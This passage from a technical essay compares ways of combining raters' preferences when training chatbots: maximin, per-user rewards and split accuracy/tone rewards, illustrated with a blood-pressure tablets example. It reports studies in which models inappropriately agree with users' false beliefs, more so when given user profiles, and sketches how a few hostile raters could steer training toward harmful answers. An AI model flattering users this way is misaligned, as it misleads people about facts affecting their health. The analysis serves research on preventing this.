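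These opinions came from real people rather than GPT-4 or a program, but counting each country's most popular answer as the winner removed all disagreement within a country. The test also measured whether the model could rank survey answers, not whether anyone preferred its responses.

The policy was also told which country each question came from. Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the prompt includes the group, the ideal policy under worst-case training gives each group its own best responses, as it would under ordinary training. The policy can write B for the specialist and A for the ordinary raters. Weighting the groups then affects only how training divides its effort between them when data or model size is limited. This setup can't show how well maximin settles a conflict over a single response that everyone will receive. Ramesh and colleagues also note that their method has little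 advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

### Adding ten to the specialist's rewards

The main technical objection to maximin is that it depends on the level of each group's rewards, which we can't infer from raters' choices. Adding 10 to all the specialist's rewards changes no predicted choice, but it makes the ordinary raters the worse-off group whatever the policy does. Maximin then trains on their reward alone, and the policy favours A instead of C. At β = 1, A's share rises from 13.6% to 86.7%.

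Smaller changes move the policy part of the way. If the developer adds more than about 6 points to the specialist's rewards, the ordinary raters decide alone. If the developer subtracts more than about 2.2 points, the specialist decides alone and the policy writes B 73% of the time. Every compromise between those two policies corresponds to some number in between, and the developer can't determine from the comparisons which number is right.

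Shirali and colleagues generalise this in their Proposition 3.1. If a rule f combines the groups' rewards for a response into one reward, and adding constants to the groups' rewards never changes the trained policy, then f must be a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant.

The proof is short. Write r for the list of all groups' rewards for one response, and s for the list for another. Let c be any list of constants, one per group. A trained policy depends on differences in combined reward, so f(s + c) − f(r + c) must be the same for every c. The difference can therefore depend only on s − r, which means that there is some function ψ with

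f(s + c) − f(r + c) = ψ(s − r).

Choosing c = −r shows that f equals ψ plus a constant, so ψ(a + b) = ψ(a) + ψ(b) for any two lists a and b. This is Cauchy's functional equation. If f is continuous or never falls when a reward rises, the only solutions are weighted sums. The argument assumes that the responses are varied enough for the rewards to take any value in some range.

The average reward passes this test, as does any other weighted average. The minimum fails it, and so does the product of the groups' rewards, another fairness rule from economics. Shirali and colleagues conclude that the average is the natural choice, because other weights would count some people more than others, which would need a strong justification.

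Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum over whole policies, not over single responses, but this does little to settle which group is worst off. Although the unknown constant can differ between prompts, only its average over prompts affects which group looks worst off, so one undetermined number remains for each group. Neither of their algorithms sets that number.

The objection also doesn't prove that the groups' levels of welfare are meaningless. A student who gets no useful advice on paying for college may well be worse off than one who has to skip a paragraph about grants. But a developer who wants to use that comparison needs evidence other than choices between responses.

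### Measuring each group against a baseline

Defenders of maximin can instead subtract a baseline from each group's reward before comparing groups. If the baseline contains the same unknown constant as the reward, the constant cancels out.

One baseline is the starting model. Each group's outcome is then its gain, which is its expected reward under the new policy minus that under the starting model. Another baseline is the best policy for the group, and the outcome is then the group's shortfall from the expected reward under that policy. Mukherjee and colleagues define such a shortfall to measure how much a group loses through estimation error, though they still train on the rewards themselves. Shirali and colleagues mention a method by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis that combines expectation-maximization with DPO to minimise a form of worst-case regret, where "regret" is another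 name for a shortfall.

The table shows the best maximin policy in the tablets example under each measure, without a penalty for straying from the starting model.

| Measure of a group's outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, as in the original example | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reward, with 10 added to the specialist's | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gain over a starting model that writes A, B and C equally often | 19% | 0% | 81% |
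| Gain over a starting model that writes A 80% of the time, B 10% and C 10% | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| Shortfall from the group's own best policy | 14% | 0% | 86% |

Adding 10 to the specialist's rewards doesn't change the results with gains or shortfalls, so both measures solve the problem of constants. Proposition 3.1 doesn't apply to them because it covers only rules that judge a response by the rewards for that response, and a gain or shortfall also depends on the rewards for other responses. Shirali and colleagues observe that the proposition doesn't apply to Borda count for the same reason, and that this dependence on other responses causes Borda count's problems.

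Using gains makes the result depend on the starting model. If that model already tells most people to stop their tablets, the ordinary raters start from a high baseline, so any correction counts as a loss for them. Maximin training then avoids that loss, and the policy keeps giving A 76% of the time. A developer could instead use a fixed response as the baseline, such as a polite refusal, but would have to justify treating every group as equally well off when it receives that response.

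Shortfalls depend on what else the policy could have written. Suppose the policy can also write Response E, a page of clinical trial statistics that the specialist scores at 5 and the ordinary raters at −10. The specialist's best possible reward rises from 3 to 5, so the specialist's shortfall grows by 2 for every other response. The best policy changes from 14% A and 86% C to 33% B and 67% C, even though it never writes E.

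Both measures still depend on the scale of the rewards, and the same change of scale moves the share of A in opposite directions under the two. If the specialist's rewards double, perhaps only because the specialist answered more consistently, the specialist's gains and shortfalls both double. Larger gains make the specialist look better off, which raises the share of A under the gain measure from 19% to 22%. Larger shortfalls make the specialist look worse off, which lowers the share of A under the shortfall measure from 14% to zero.

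The loss that Ramesh and colleagues use is a third possibility. It depends only on differences between implied rewards, so constants don't affect it. But it measures how predictable a group's choices are, not how well the policy serves the group. Even a perfect model of a group's choices has an average loss of about 0.10 if its members pick the response they like better 98% of the time, and 0.50 if they do so 80% of the time. The second group would therefore look worse off even if the policy gave both groups exactly what they wanted.

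### A cluster that clicks at random

A group that chooses at random shows how much the measure matters. Suppose the clustering finds some raters who barely read the responses. They have no preference for the policy to satisfy, and the reward model fitted to them gives every response the same score.

Under the gain measure, this cluster's gain is always zero, so the smallest gain of any group can't exceed zero. Moving away from the starting model incurs a penalty and can't raise that minimum, so the best policy is the starting model. Training therefore benefits no one, and in the tablets example a third of users would still get A.

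The comparison loss leads to the same result when one policy serves everyone without knowing their group. The starting model gives every group a loss of exactly 0.69, which is the lowest any policy can reach for the random cluster. Any policy that favours one compared response over another would raise that cluster's loss. If the prompt identifies the group, the policy can still learn what the other groups want, but the training program shifts more and more weight to the random cluster, whose loss can't fall below 0.69.

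Shortfalls are much safer than plain rewards when a group has no preferences. Such a group is always as well off as it can be, so its shortfall is zero and it never counts as the worst off. With plain rewards, the outcome again depends on the arbitrary constant. If the random cluster's flat reward is zero, it is lower than the 1.64 that maximin can give the other groups, so the random cluster counts as the worst off and the policy stays at the starting model.

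Mukherjee and colleagues present a lemma that the worst-off group under maximin is the one whose own ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most evenly over responses. The lemma can't hold for every choice of constants, since adding 10 to the specialist's rewards changes who is worst off but leaves each group's ideal policy unchanged. It still describes a real danger, because a group with weak or erratic preferences has a spread-out ideal policy and little to gain from any response, so some choices of constants will make it always look badly served.

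Asking raters the same questions twice can expose this kind of cluster, because people who choose at random repeat only half their choices. It would not expose a group that is consistently wrong.

### Should the worst-off group decide?

Chakraborty and colleagues justify maximin by the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which holds that a society should raise the welfare of whoever has the least. The rule is most attractive when a minority has a distinct interest that a majority can easily outvote. In the Pell Grant example, leaving the grant out would give a higher average reward if low-income students made up 10% of users instead of 20%. Minimising the largest shortfall would make the chatbot mention the grant 83% of the time, however few low-income students there were.

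Maximin can also protect a minority that is right. In the tablets example, it keeps the four ordinary raters' approval from outweighing the specialist's objection, and it would do so even if only one rater in a thousand were a specialist. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which rater has the relevant knowledge.

But maximin protects the specialist only because the specialist's predicted reward is low, and a mistaken group, such as raters who believe that vaccines cause autism, can also have a low predicted reward. If careful judgment means judgment that can be checked, a group's dissatisfaction is not evidence about who is right.

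A hostile cluster can do more damage, because measuring shortfalls protects the policy from raters who have no preferences but gives more influence to raters with extreme ones. Suppose some raters want the chatbot to harm people, and prefer A to both B and C by 10 points. Under the shortfall measure, the best policy then writes A 62.5% of the time, up from 14%, and B otherwise. Three such raters among thousands would be enough, provided the clustering gave them a reward of their own. Their preference doesn't have to be sincere, because raters who consistently choose A will look exactly like raters who care intensely about it.

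Chakraborty, Ramesh, Mukherjee and their colleagues tested maximin only on minorities whose preferences they had already decided to respect. None of their experiments, which used film reviews, written instructions, opinion surveys and maths problems, included a cluster that was careless, wrong about facts or acting in bad faith. The closest was the P3 group, which wanted unfriendly answers. That preference is unusual, but GPT-4 followed the instruction faithfully, and nothing suggests that the answers were false or dangerous. In the maths experiment, both groups gave some weight to correct answers.

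The case for maximin depends heavily on that decision. Strong protection makes sense for a group that the developer has independent reasons to think has a legitimate interest, such as low-income students in college advice. Expectation-maximization provides no such reasons for the clusters it finds. Coyne's argument for letting raters decide rests on their being a fair sample of the public. On that view, a cluster has authority only as part of such a sample, not because an algorithm separated it from everyone else.

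Ramesh and colleagues' parameter χ can limit the damage when the developer isn't sure about a group. It caps the group's weight in training at (1 − χ) · μ + χ, where μ is the group's weight in the average. If the developer sets χ to 0.2 and weights groups by size in the average, a group with 1% of the raters can have at most about 21% of the weight. At χ = 1, the same group could have all the weight. The cap applies equally to specialists and trolls, so it also weakens the protection that made maximin attractive.

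A developer could test how serious the problem is by repeating the P1 experiment with a few simulated users replaced. The replacements would choose at random in one version, consistently prefer answers containing a particular false claim in another, and prefer harmful answers in a third. The developer would cluster the users without labels, train policies on the gain, the shortfall and the plain average of the clusters' rewards, and record how the two original groups fared as the number of replacements grew. Checking the policies' answers for the false claim would also show how many raters are enough to get the claim into answers that everyone receives.

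## Should each user get their own reward?

Maximin can let a handful of raters change the answers that everyone receives. With a per-user reward, a rater's preferences affect only that rater's responses. If three people want the chatbot to approve of them stopping their medication, it approves only for those three. The developer also doesn't have to compare one person's rewards with another's, so the unknown constants and scales that complicate maximin hardly matter. Raters also have little reason to exaggerate, since they aren't competing with other raters.

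To give each user their own reward, the developer needs a policy that can answer the same question differently for different people, and enough information about each person to predict what they would like.

### How one developer can serve many rewards

Training a separate policy for each user would take too many resources, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's tests, a reward model fitted to one person's answers alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. The developer would then have to train and store a language model for every user.

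Training one policy that takes information about the user as an extra input is cheaper. Write h for that information. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y, u) ] − β · KL( π(· | x, h) ‖ π₀(· | x) ),

where the average runs over users as well as prompts and responses. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( r̄(x, y, h) / β ),

where r̄ is the average reward among users with the same h. If h identifies the user exactly, r̄ is that user's own reward.

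One choice for h is the code that Poddar and colleagues infer from comparisons. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, instead use a written persona. A language model writes it by summarising a user's past conversations, noting for example that the user likes statistics. They then sample 64 responses to one of the user's requests and score them with a reward model that is given the persona. DPO trains the policy, which is also given the persona, to favour the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one. The reward model is an existing general one that was not trained on the users' own comparisons, so it depends on the persona being right.

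*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses a few of the user's past choices as h. Each training step gives the policy several comparisons from one user and adjusts it to correctly rank the responses in another of that user's comparisons. The trained policy can adapt to a new user from a few choices without further training. In one version, it writes a description of the user before answering, which would let the user see what the policy has assumed.

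A developer can also train one policy per cluster of users. This takes only a few training runs, but everyone in a cluster gets the same policy. The gain depends on whether the clusters differ in ways that matter, and they may not. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) split 21 raters into two clusters. The separate reward models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, compared with 52.1% for a shared model. All three figures are close to guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about clustering in general.

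The last option is best-of-N, with the user's own reward model choosing among the sampled responses. This works even when the developer can't retrain the model that writes the responses, but it needs many draws to find a response which that model rarely writes. If the starting model writes A (reassures and agrees), B (corrects bluntly) and C (urges a talk with the doctor) equally often, drawing four responses and keeping the specialist's favourite returns B 80% of the time. If it writes B only 1% of the time and splits the rest between A and C, four draws return B 4% of the time. Training at β = 0.25 would raise B to 52%, and best-of-N would need 74 draws per question to match that.

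| Method | Policy training | Extra work for each question | Stored for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy per user | One run per user | None | A model |
| Policy per cluster | One run per cluster | None | A cluster label |
| One policy with the user as input | One run across many users | A longer input | A persona, code or past choices |
| Choosing among N responses | None | Writing and scoring N responses | Reward weights |

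### What a new user receives

When a user has no history, h is blank and r̄ is the average over everyone. In the tablets example, a new user therefore gets the average-reward policy, which tells 59.4% of people that stopping is fine. The developer has to leave h blank in some training examples, or the policy won't learn how to respond to users with no history.

A single choice by a user can greatly change the policy's answer. If a new user prefers C to A on the tablets question, the probability that they have the specialist's tastes rises from 20%, the share of raters who are specialists, to 68%. At β = 1, the best policy then writes A 3% of the time. If the user prefers A to C instead, it writes A about 87% of the time.

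Developers can also ask new users to choose between pairs of responses. Shenfeld and colleagues select the pairs for which they are least certain of the user's preference. They learned as much from 15 of these pairs as from more than 40 random ones.

Jin and colleagues' results suggest that training a policy on personal rewards needn't make it worse when it has no information about the user. On AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction-following without user information, the policy trained on personal rewards had a length-adjusted win rate of 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for one trained on shared rewards. They also tested the policies on conversations from 100 real users. A language model compared each response with ChatGPT's original response, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

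| Policy | Fits the user, no persona given | Fits the user, persona given | Overall, no persona given | Overall, persona given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 39.8 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Trained on shared rewards | 52.7 | 54.2 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Trained on persona-based rewards | 61.0 | 62.3 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

Without a persona, the policy trained on persona-based rewards fitted users 8.3 points better than the one trained on shared rewards. Giving it the persona added only 1.3 points, so most of the benefit didn't depend on telling the policy who was asking. The policy may have picked up clues from the conversation so far, but it may also have learned what nearly everybody wants. When Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 users, it described 84.5% as preferring a serious tone and 77.1% as preferring a clear structure. Learning such common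 preferences should help the policy serve new users, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the policy adapts to individuals.

### Why a shared policy can't suit everyone

The case for a per-user reward is strongest when users' preferences conflict. Among the same 5,000 users, 49.9% seemed to want expansive answers and 36.0% concise ones. A shared policy has to disappoint one group or the other. In Shirali and colleagues' example of three types of user who want summaries of different lengths, the best single length gives an average reward of 1.33, while giving each type its favourite length raises the average to 3.

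When users differ only in taste, such as whether they like short summaries, nobody is mistaken. If careful judgment means what each user would judge on reflection, then each user has a separate target. An expert has no special knowledge of someone else's tastes, and anyone who sets the reward model to an average or a panel would have to justify overriding a preference that affects only the person who holds it. If people are the authorities on their own tastes, only a per-user reward treats them that way.

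People's circumstances differ too. Someone with a nut allergy should get a different recipe from someone without one, but any careful rater who knew about the allergy would agree with that. The policy needs to know the user's circumstances, but it doesn't have to be rewarded for whatever the user approves of. A developer could give the policy a user's medical history and still train it with the reward model set to a doctor.

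### What people preferred when they tried it

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 questions. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's reward weights. For each of the other 15 questions, GPT-4o wrote a plain answer and a pool of revisions with random traits, such as formality or humor, and the reward model picked one revision. The volunteers didn't know when this second part began. They preferred the personalized revision to the plain answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some almost always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent.

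This experiment chose among responses without training a policy. Singh and colleagues trained one on more than a million preferences from synthetic users, and real people preferred its answers to those of an unpersonalized model 70% of the time. This is encouraging because real people are much messier than synthetic users. But the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from fitting the individual. To measure that, each person could also compare answers written for somebody else with those of the unpersonalized model. If the answers written for somebody else won 60% of the time, then 10 of the 20 points above an even split would have come from general improvement rather than from fitting the individual.

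Other tests had people stand in for the user. Jin and colleagues had ten participants judge 50 turns each from other people's conversations, and the policy trained on persona-based rewards beat the original Llama 74.0% of the time. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) compared a learned method with putting a persona in the prompt. Three volunteers read a stated preference and picked the answer that fitted it better. The learned method won 90 comparisons, lost 66 and tied 40, a lead that could be due to chance. *P-GenRM* (2026) trained policies directly on a personalized reward model's scores, but language models rated the results.

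Ratings from language models are a problem for per-user rewards. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people check each stage of personalization on conversations from 50 real users. Language models often inferred too much about the users. They turned one translation request into "is learning French" and a fictional cover letter into five years of marketing experience. The models then marked 40 to 60% of a user's attributes as relevant to a new question, while human annotators marked about 20%.

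Even when five language models received only the user attributes that people considered relevant, annotators rated 54.6% of their personalized responses no better than generic ones. Language models used as raters gave higher ratings than people did, and several openly available ones favoured responses that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, though people hardly cared whether a response did.

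Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict the human ratings, but these reached a correlation of only about 0.3. Part of the difficulty is that the annotators disagreed, as their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. Averaging ratings removes some of this disagreement. If the target was an average of three annotators, a perfect model of what they had in common could reach about 0.77, so the reward models missed a good deal. But they predicted a combined rating, not each annotator's own, and none of the annotators was the user. Zhang and colleagues say the user should ideally be the judge, and suggest reward models for individual users as future work.

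### The same user, before and after checking

The per-user reward does worst in the tablets example when it predicts an ordinary user perfectly. That user scores A at 4, and the policy writes A 86.7% of the time, compared with 59.4% under the average. The average included the specialist's objection, but a per-user reward leaves out everyone else who might have known better. It therefore gives a false belief the most influence over answers to the person who holds it. If one user in a hundred believes that vaccines cause autism, the other 99 would easily outvote that user in an average, but a per-user reward trains the policy to agree with the false belief when answering that user.

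The user's authority doesn't justify this outcome. Suppose the same user learns that high blood pressure often causes no symptoms, and now scores the three responses at −3, 1 and 3. Training on those rewards makes the policy write A 0.2% of the time and C 88%. Both policies follow the same person's preferences, and they differ only because the developer asked at different times. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study also changed their judgments once they learned what they had bought.

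How often the problem arises depends on how much people like agreement when they are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tried to measure this. It counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a response fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction, because a chatbot should agree with true claims and respect preferences that the user really has.

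A language model first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. It then rates the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), and uses both labels to judge whether the agreement was appropriate. Its judgments matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92.0% of 299 responses. They also matched the verdicts five experts had reached together on 92.9% of 99 harder examples.

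Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the grader on three public datasets of human comparisons. The gap in the table is how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who compared the responses | Equally agreeable pairs | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
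| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after following three families of open models through training. It found that imitating example answers usually added the most sycophancy. On factual questions, preference training then reduced sycophancy in two families and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in the third.

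These results are less reassuring for per-user rewards. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is closest to how a developer would learn such rewards, because its voters are users choosing the response they personally prefer. It also has by far the largest gap on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, and its overall gap rises from 7.8 points when the stakes are low to 16.3 when they are high. The datasets differ in their questions and responses as well as their raters, so we can't attribute the larger gap to people judging answers to their own questions. The larger gap is still a reason to be wary of treating a user's vote as their considered view.

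### What a profile does to the answers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether chatbots agree more when given information about the user. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 synthetic personas. Each message contained a claim that a chatbot might accept too readily. They sent the messages to 14 models, varying the accompanying material.

| Material before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
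|---|---|
| Matching one-paragraph profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation in the persona's voice | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation involving a persona, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, without a profile | −1.45 |

The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the increase didn't come from simply adding a profile. It ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer's choice of model may therefore matter as much as the choice to personalize.

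*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with real histories instead of synthetic personas. Over two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without each student's history. A language model judged whether the advice agreed with the person seeking it, meaning that it never suggested they had done something wrong. A short memory profile of the student increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, although Llama became 25% more agreeable when given the full conversations.

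These percentages aren't comparable with Meta's 6.97 points, because the measures differ and Jain and colleagues didn't check each claim for validity. Their students did rate one kind of response themselves, which was two models' explanations of political topics. The explanations reflected a student's views more closely, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model had correctly inferred those views from the history. Some students may have welcomed this, but an explanation of a tax policy that leans towards what the reader already thinks is harder to defend than a summary of the right length.

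### The experiment that is missing

Both studies gave a user profile to a finished model and did not train a policy on per-user rewards, so they don't show what such training would do. It could make sycophancy worse by rewarding the policy for guessing what the user believes and agreeing. It could also help, if users' own choices favoured correction more often than the models guessed they would.

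Part of Meta's study suggests how to find out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic responses. For each value, a language model wrote one scoring rule that rewarded it and another that rewarded its opposite. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each rule. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when training rewarded the values and 36.9% when it rewarded their opposites. This gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap had no consistent direction.

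A developer could keep this setup and replace the scoring rules with people's rewards. Several hundred people would compare responses to questions with checked answers, including some questions they get wrong themselves. The developer would train one policy on the average reward and another on per-user rewards, with the same prompts and the same β. Each policy would then answer new questions with the user's own profile, with a stranger's profile and with no profile. Testing both policies under all three conditions would separate the effect of the training from the effect of the profile, which isn't possible with the existing studies. Each measurement in the Meta experiment used 3,328 messages, which gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The developer would therefore need several training runs to detect a 3-point effect reliably.

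The same people should also judge the answers twice, once immediately and once after consulting sources. If they still preferred the personal policy's answers after checking, that would support per-user rewards much more strongly than any of the win rates above.

### Keeping the personal part personal

One reply to the problem is to personalize the chatbot's style but not the facts it gives. This works well in the tablets example, where users get accurate advice in the manner they like. If the developer rules out A because it gives false reassurance, the policy trained on per-user rewards writes C 88% of the time for the ordinary raters and B 73% of the time for the specialist.

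Separating manner from facts is harder in practice. In Meta's experiment, a scoring rule for supportiveness rewarded responses that validated the user's views, even though supportiveness sounds like a matter of style. The rule for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", though nobody had asked for rules about agreement. A reward model that learns a user's taste for warmth from comparisons could also learn to reward agreement if the warmer responses in the data were the ones that agreed with the user.

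As a related precaution, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the user's profile when a question calls for correction. That would reduce the pressure to agree, but it could remove information the answer needs. For example, someone asking whether to stop their tablets may have mentioned another drug last week. A developer would do better to keep the medical history and drop the user's opinions, though this requires telling the two apart.

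Another reply accepts that the user is the authority but changes when the developer consults them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. It would learn from later signals, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals, instead of approval at the end of a reply. These signals are late and sparse, and it is hard to tell which of many conversations caused them. A developer unwilling to wait for them could collect both quick and checked ratings from some users, treat the two kinds as coming from different raters, and train the policy on the predicted checked ratings. For users who had given only quick ratings, the developer would be assuming that checking would change their minds in the way it changed other people's, and they might reasonably resent that.

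Anderson and colleagues would also let users choose in advance whether the chatbot should carry out their requests, think problems through with them or challenge them. A user who asks for a coach is expressing a more considered preference than when they later give a criticism a low rating. The chatbot would have to explain its disagreement, and the user could overrule it. This respects users' authority better than silently predicting what they ought to want, but it doesn't help users who never ask to be challenged.

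Users who don't want to be corrected may need correction most. Across the 14 models in the Meta study, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user's message signalled that they didn't want disagreement, and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. The human comparisons also showed a stronger preference for validation when users signalled that they didn't want disagreement. Per-user rewards would probably widen this difference, because the users least willing to be corrected would train the policy not to correct them.

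For this reason, developers need limits on what may vary by user. Anderson and colleagues propose constraints to protect other people from harm, keep facts the same for everyone, and prevent the chatbot from challenging some groups while flattering others. Users have authority over the length and tone of their answers and which of their goals matter most, but not over whether a drug interaction is dangerous or how the chatbot helps them act toward other people. Within those limits, a wrong guess about a user usually leads to an answer they don't like, and they can say so.

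## Can different questions get different raters, and how would the choice be tested?

If facts should stay the same for everyone while tone may vary, no single rater setting can cover a whole answer. Coyne would use a separate rating process for each dimension of an answer, just as he would for dosage and political controversy. For example, he would consult the community on what counts as offensive. He notes that even helpfulness, which developers often treat as one quality, includes correctness, coherence, complexity and length.

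Coyne leaves open how much each dimension should count when dimensions conflict. He argues that any single reward already weighs them implicitly, and that developers could set the weights using their own judgment, evidence or a representative vote. The developer still needs a formula to train on in each case.

### A split reward for the tablets question

In one possible design, a specialist judges accuracy, the user's own taste decides the tone, and a safety floor rules out dangerous responses. The policy maximises

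E[ r_acc(x, y, specialist) + λ · r_tone(x, y, user) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

and may write only responses with s(x, y) ≥ s_min. Here s is a predicted safety score, s_min is the floor, and λ sets how much tone counts relative to accuracy. Coyne would leave tone to the company, but this design gives it to the user because the user has to read the answer.

With the comfort and accuracy features from earlier and λ = 1, the three responses score as follows:

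| Response | Accuracy, judged by the specialist | Tone, for an ordinary user | Total, ordinary user asking | Total, specialist asking | Passes the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reassures and agrees | −3 | 4 | 1 | −3 | no |
| B: corrects bluntly | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| C: urges a talk with the doctor | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | yes |

At β = 1, ordinary users get C 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, a specialist who asks gets the reverse, and nobody gets A.

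The floor makes little difference for ordinary users, who would get A only 3.5% of the time without it. It matters more for a user whose choices imply a weight of 3 on comfort instead of 1. For that user, A scores 9 and C scores 8, so the policy writes A 73% of the time without the floor and C 99% of the time with it.

Adding up points from a scoring rubric can cause the same problem. A rubric in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 3 to 4 points for a clear factual error, such as recommending something that doesn't exist, and gives up to 5 points for personalization. If a developer added the two, the points for personalization could fully offset the deduction for a factual error.

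The floor has to apply to each response, because a limit on average harm would let the policy give A to a few users as long as its other answers were safe enough. The developer can subtract a large penalty from the reward of every response below the floor. At β = 1, a penalty of 10 divides the odds of such a response by about 22,000.

The safety score also needs a rater setting, so the developer still has to decide whose view of harm counts. If one rater's objection could put a response below the minimum, the correct answer about vaccines might not pass.

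### Where the split can fail

A developer may want the weights to depend on the question, using the user's taste for a poem and the specialist's judgment for a question about tablets. That requires a program to classify questions. Suppose the program mistakes one tablets question in ten for a request for emotional support, because the user says they are sick of taking pills. If it then applies only the user's reward, with no floor, ordinary users get A in 86.7% of those cases, or 8.7% of all tablets questions. Applying the floor to every question prevents this, provided A has a low safety score.

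Models can also answer factual questions less accurately when the questions include expressions of feeling. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell for five of the six model versions tested. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering.

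The split can also fail when a response's tone implies a factual claim. Suppose Response F says that feeling fine is a great sign and suggests mentioning the tablets at the next check-up. It contains no false statement, so the specialist might give it 1 for accuracy, and ordinary users might give it 4 for tone. Its total would be 5, compared with 4 for C. If the starting model wrote B, C and F equally often, the trained policy would write F 67% of the time for these users. But many readers of F would conclude that they can stop taking the tablets until the check-up. To catch this, the developer should ask the specialist both whether each sentence is true and what a reader would probably do after reading the response.

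Researchers disagree about how much warmth itself damages accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness.

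Shi and colleagues replied that fine-tuning on chat transcripts can cause such losses whatever the tone. They trained two versions of each of three models, one on warm rewrites of 15,870 conversations and the other on the original replies. Llama's accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 9 points in both versions. DeepSeek-R1 lost 14 points on factual recall when trained on the original replies, compared with 5 when trained on the warm rewrites. This is good evidence that warmth wasn't the main cause of the losses on these tests. But when they trained another model with a reward for empathy, it became more empathetic and got worse at factual recall and honesty. That experiment is closer to the tone reward in the split design, but they ran it only once.

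They also tested a simple way of treating different questions differently. They trained models on 4,803 examples with a direct tone for maths, logic and law, a firm tone for users' mistaken opinions, a professional tone for medicine and safety, and a warm tone for emotional support. Compared with training on the same prompts with only warm answers, this raised scores on a test of honesty under pressure by 7 to 29 points across the three models, but lowered scores on medical exam questions by 2 to 4 points. Llama resisted agreeing with users' opinions in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7% but still very low. Shi and colleagues assigned tone by the dataset each example came from, so the method could not handle a question that needed two tones at once.

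Hiding the user's profile on every factual question could prevent some errors, but it would also remove information that can improve answers. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalized models sometimes answer factual questions in line with a user's history instead of the truth. But *PersonaDual* (2026), which trains one model to switch between objective and personalized reasoning, found that relevant personal information improved answers to objective questions by nearly 3%.

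### Separate rewards for correctness and preference

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, built a split reward for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks such as planning a trip. The agent makes several attempts at each request. Every attempt gets a score Q for general quality, which covers whether it finished the task and reasoned soundly, and a score P for how well it suits user u. Training then favours attempts with a high value of

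w_q · (Q − average Q) / (spread of Q) + w_p · (P − b_u) / (spread of P for user u).

The averages and spread of Q are calculated from the attempts at the same request, and each spread is a standard deviation. The baseline b_u is usually the average P of those attempts, but it can't fall far below the user's past average. Dividing by the user's own spread stops users with widely varying scores from dominating training, but it also treats all users as if they cared equally.

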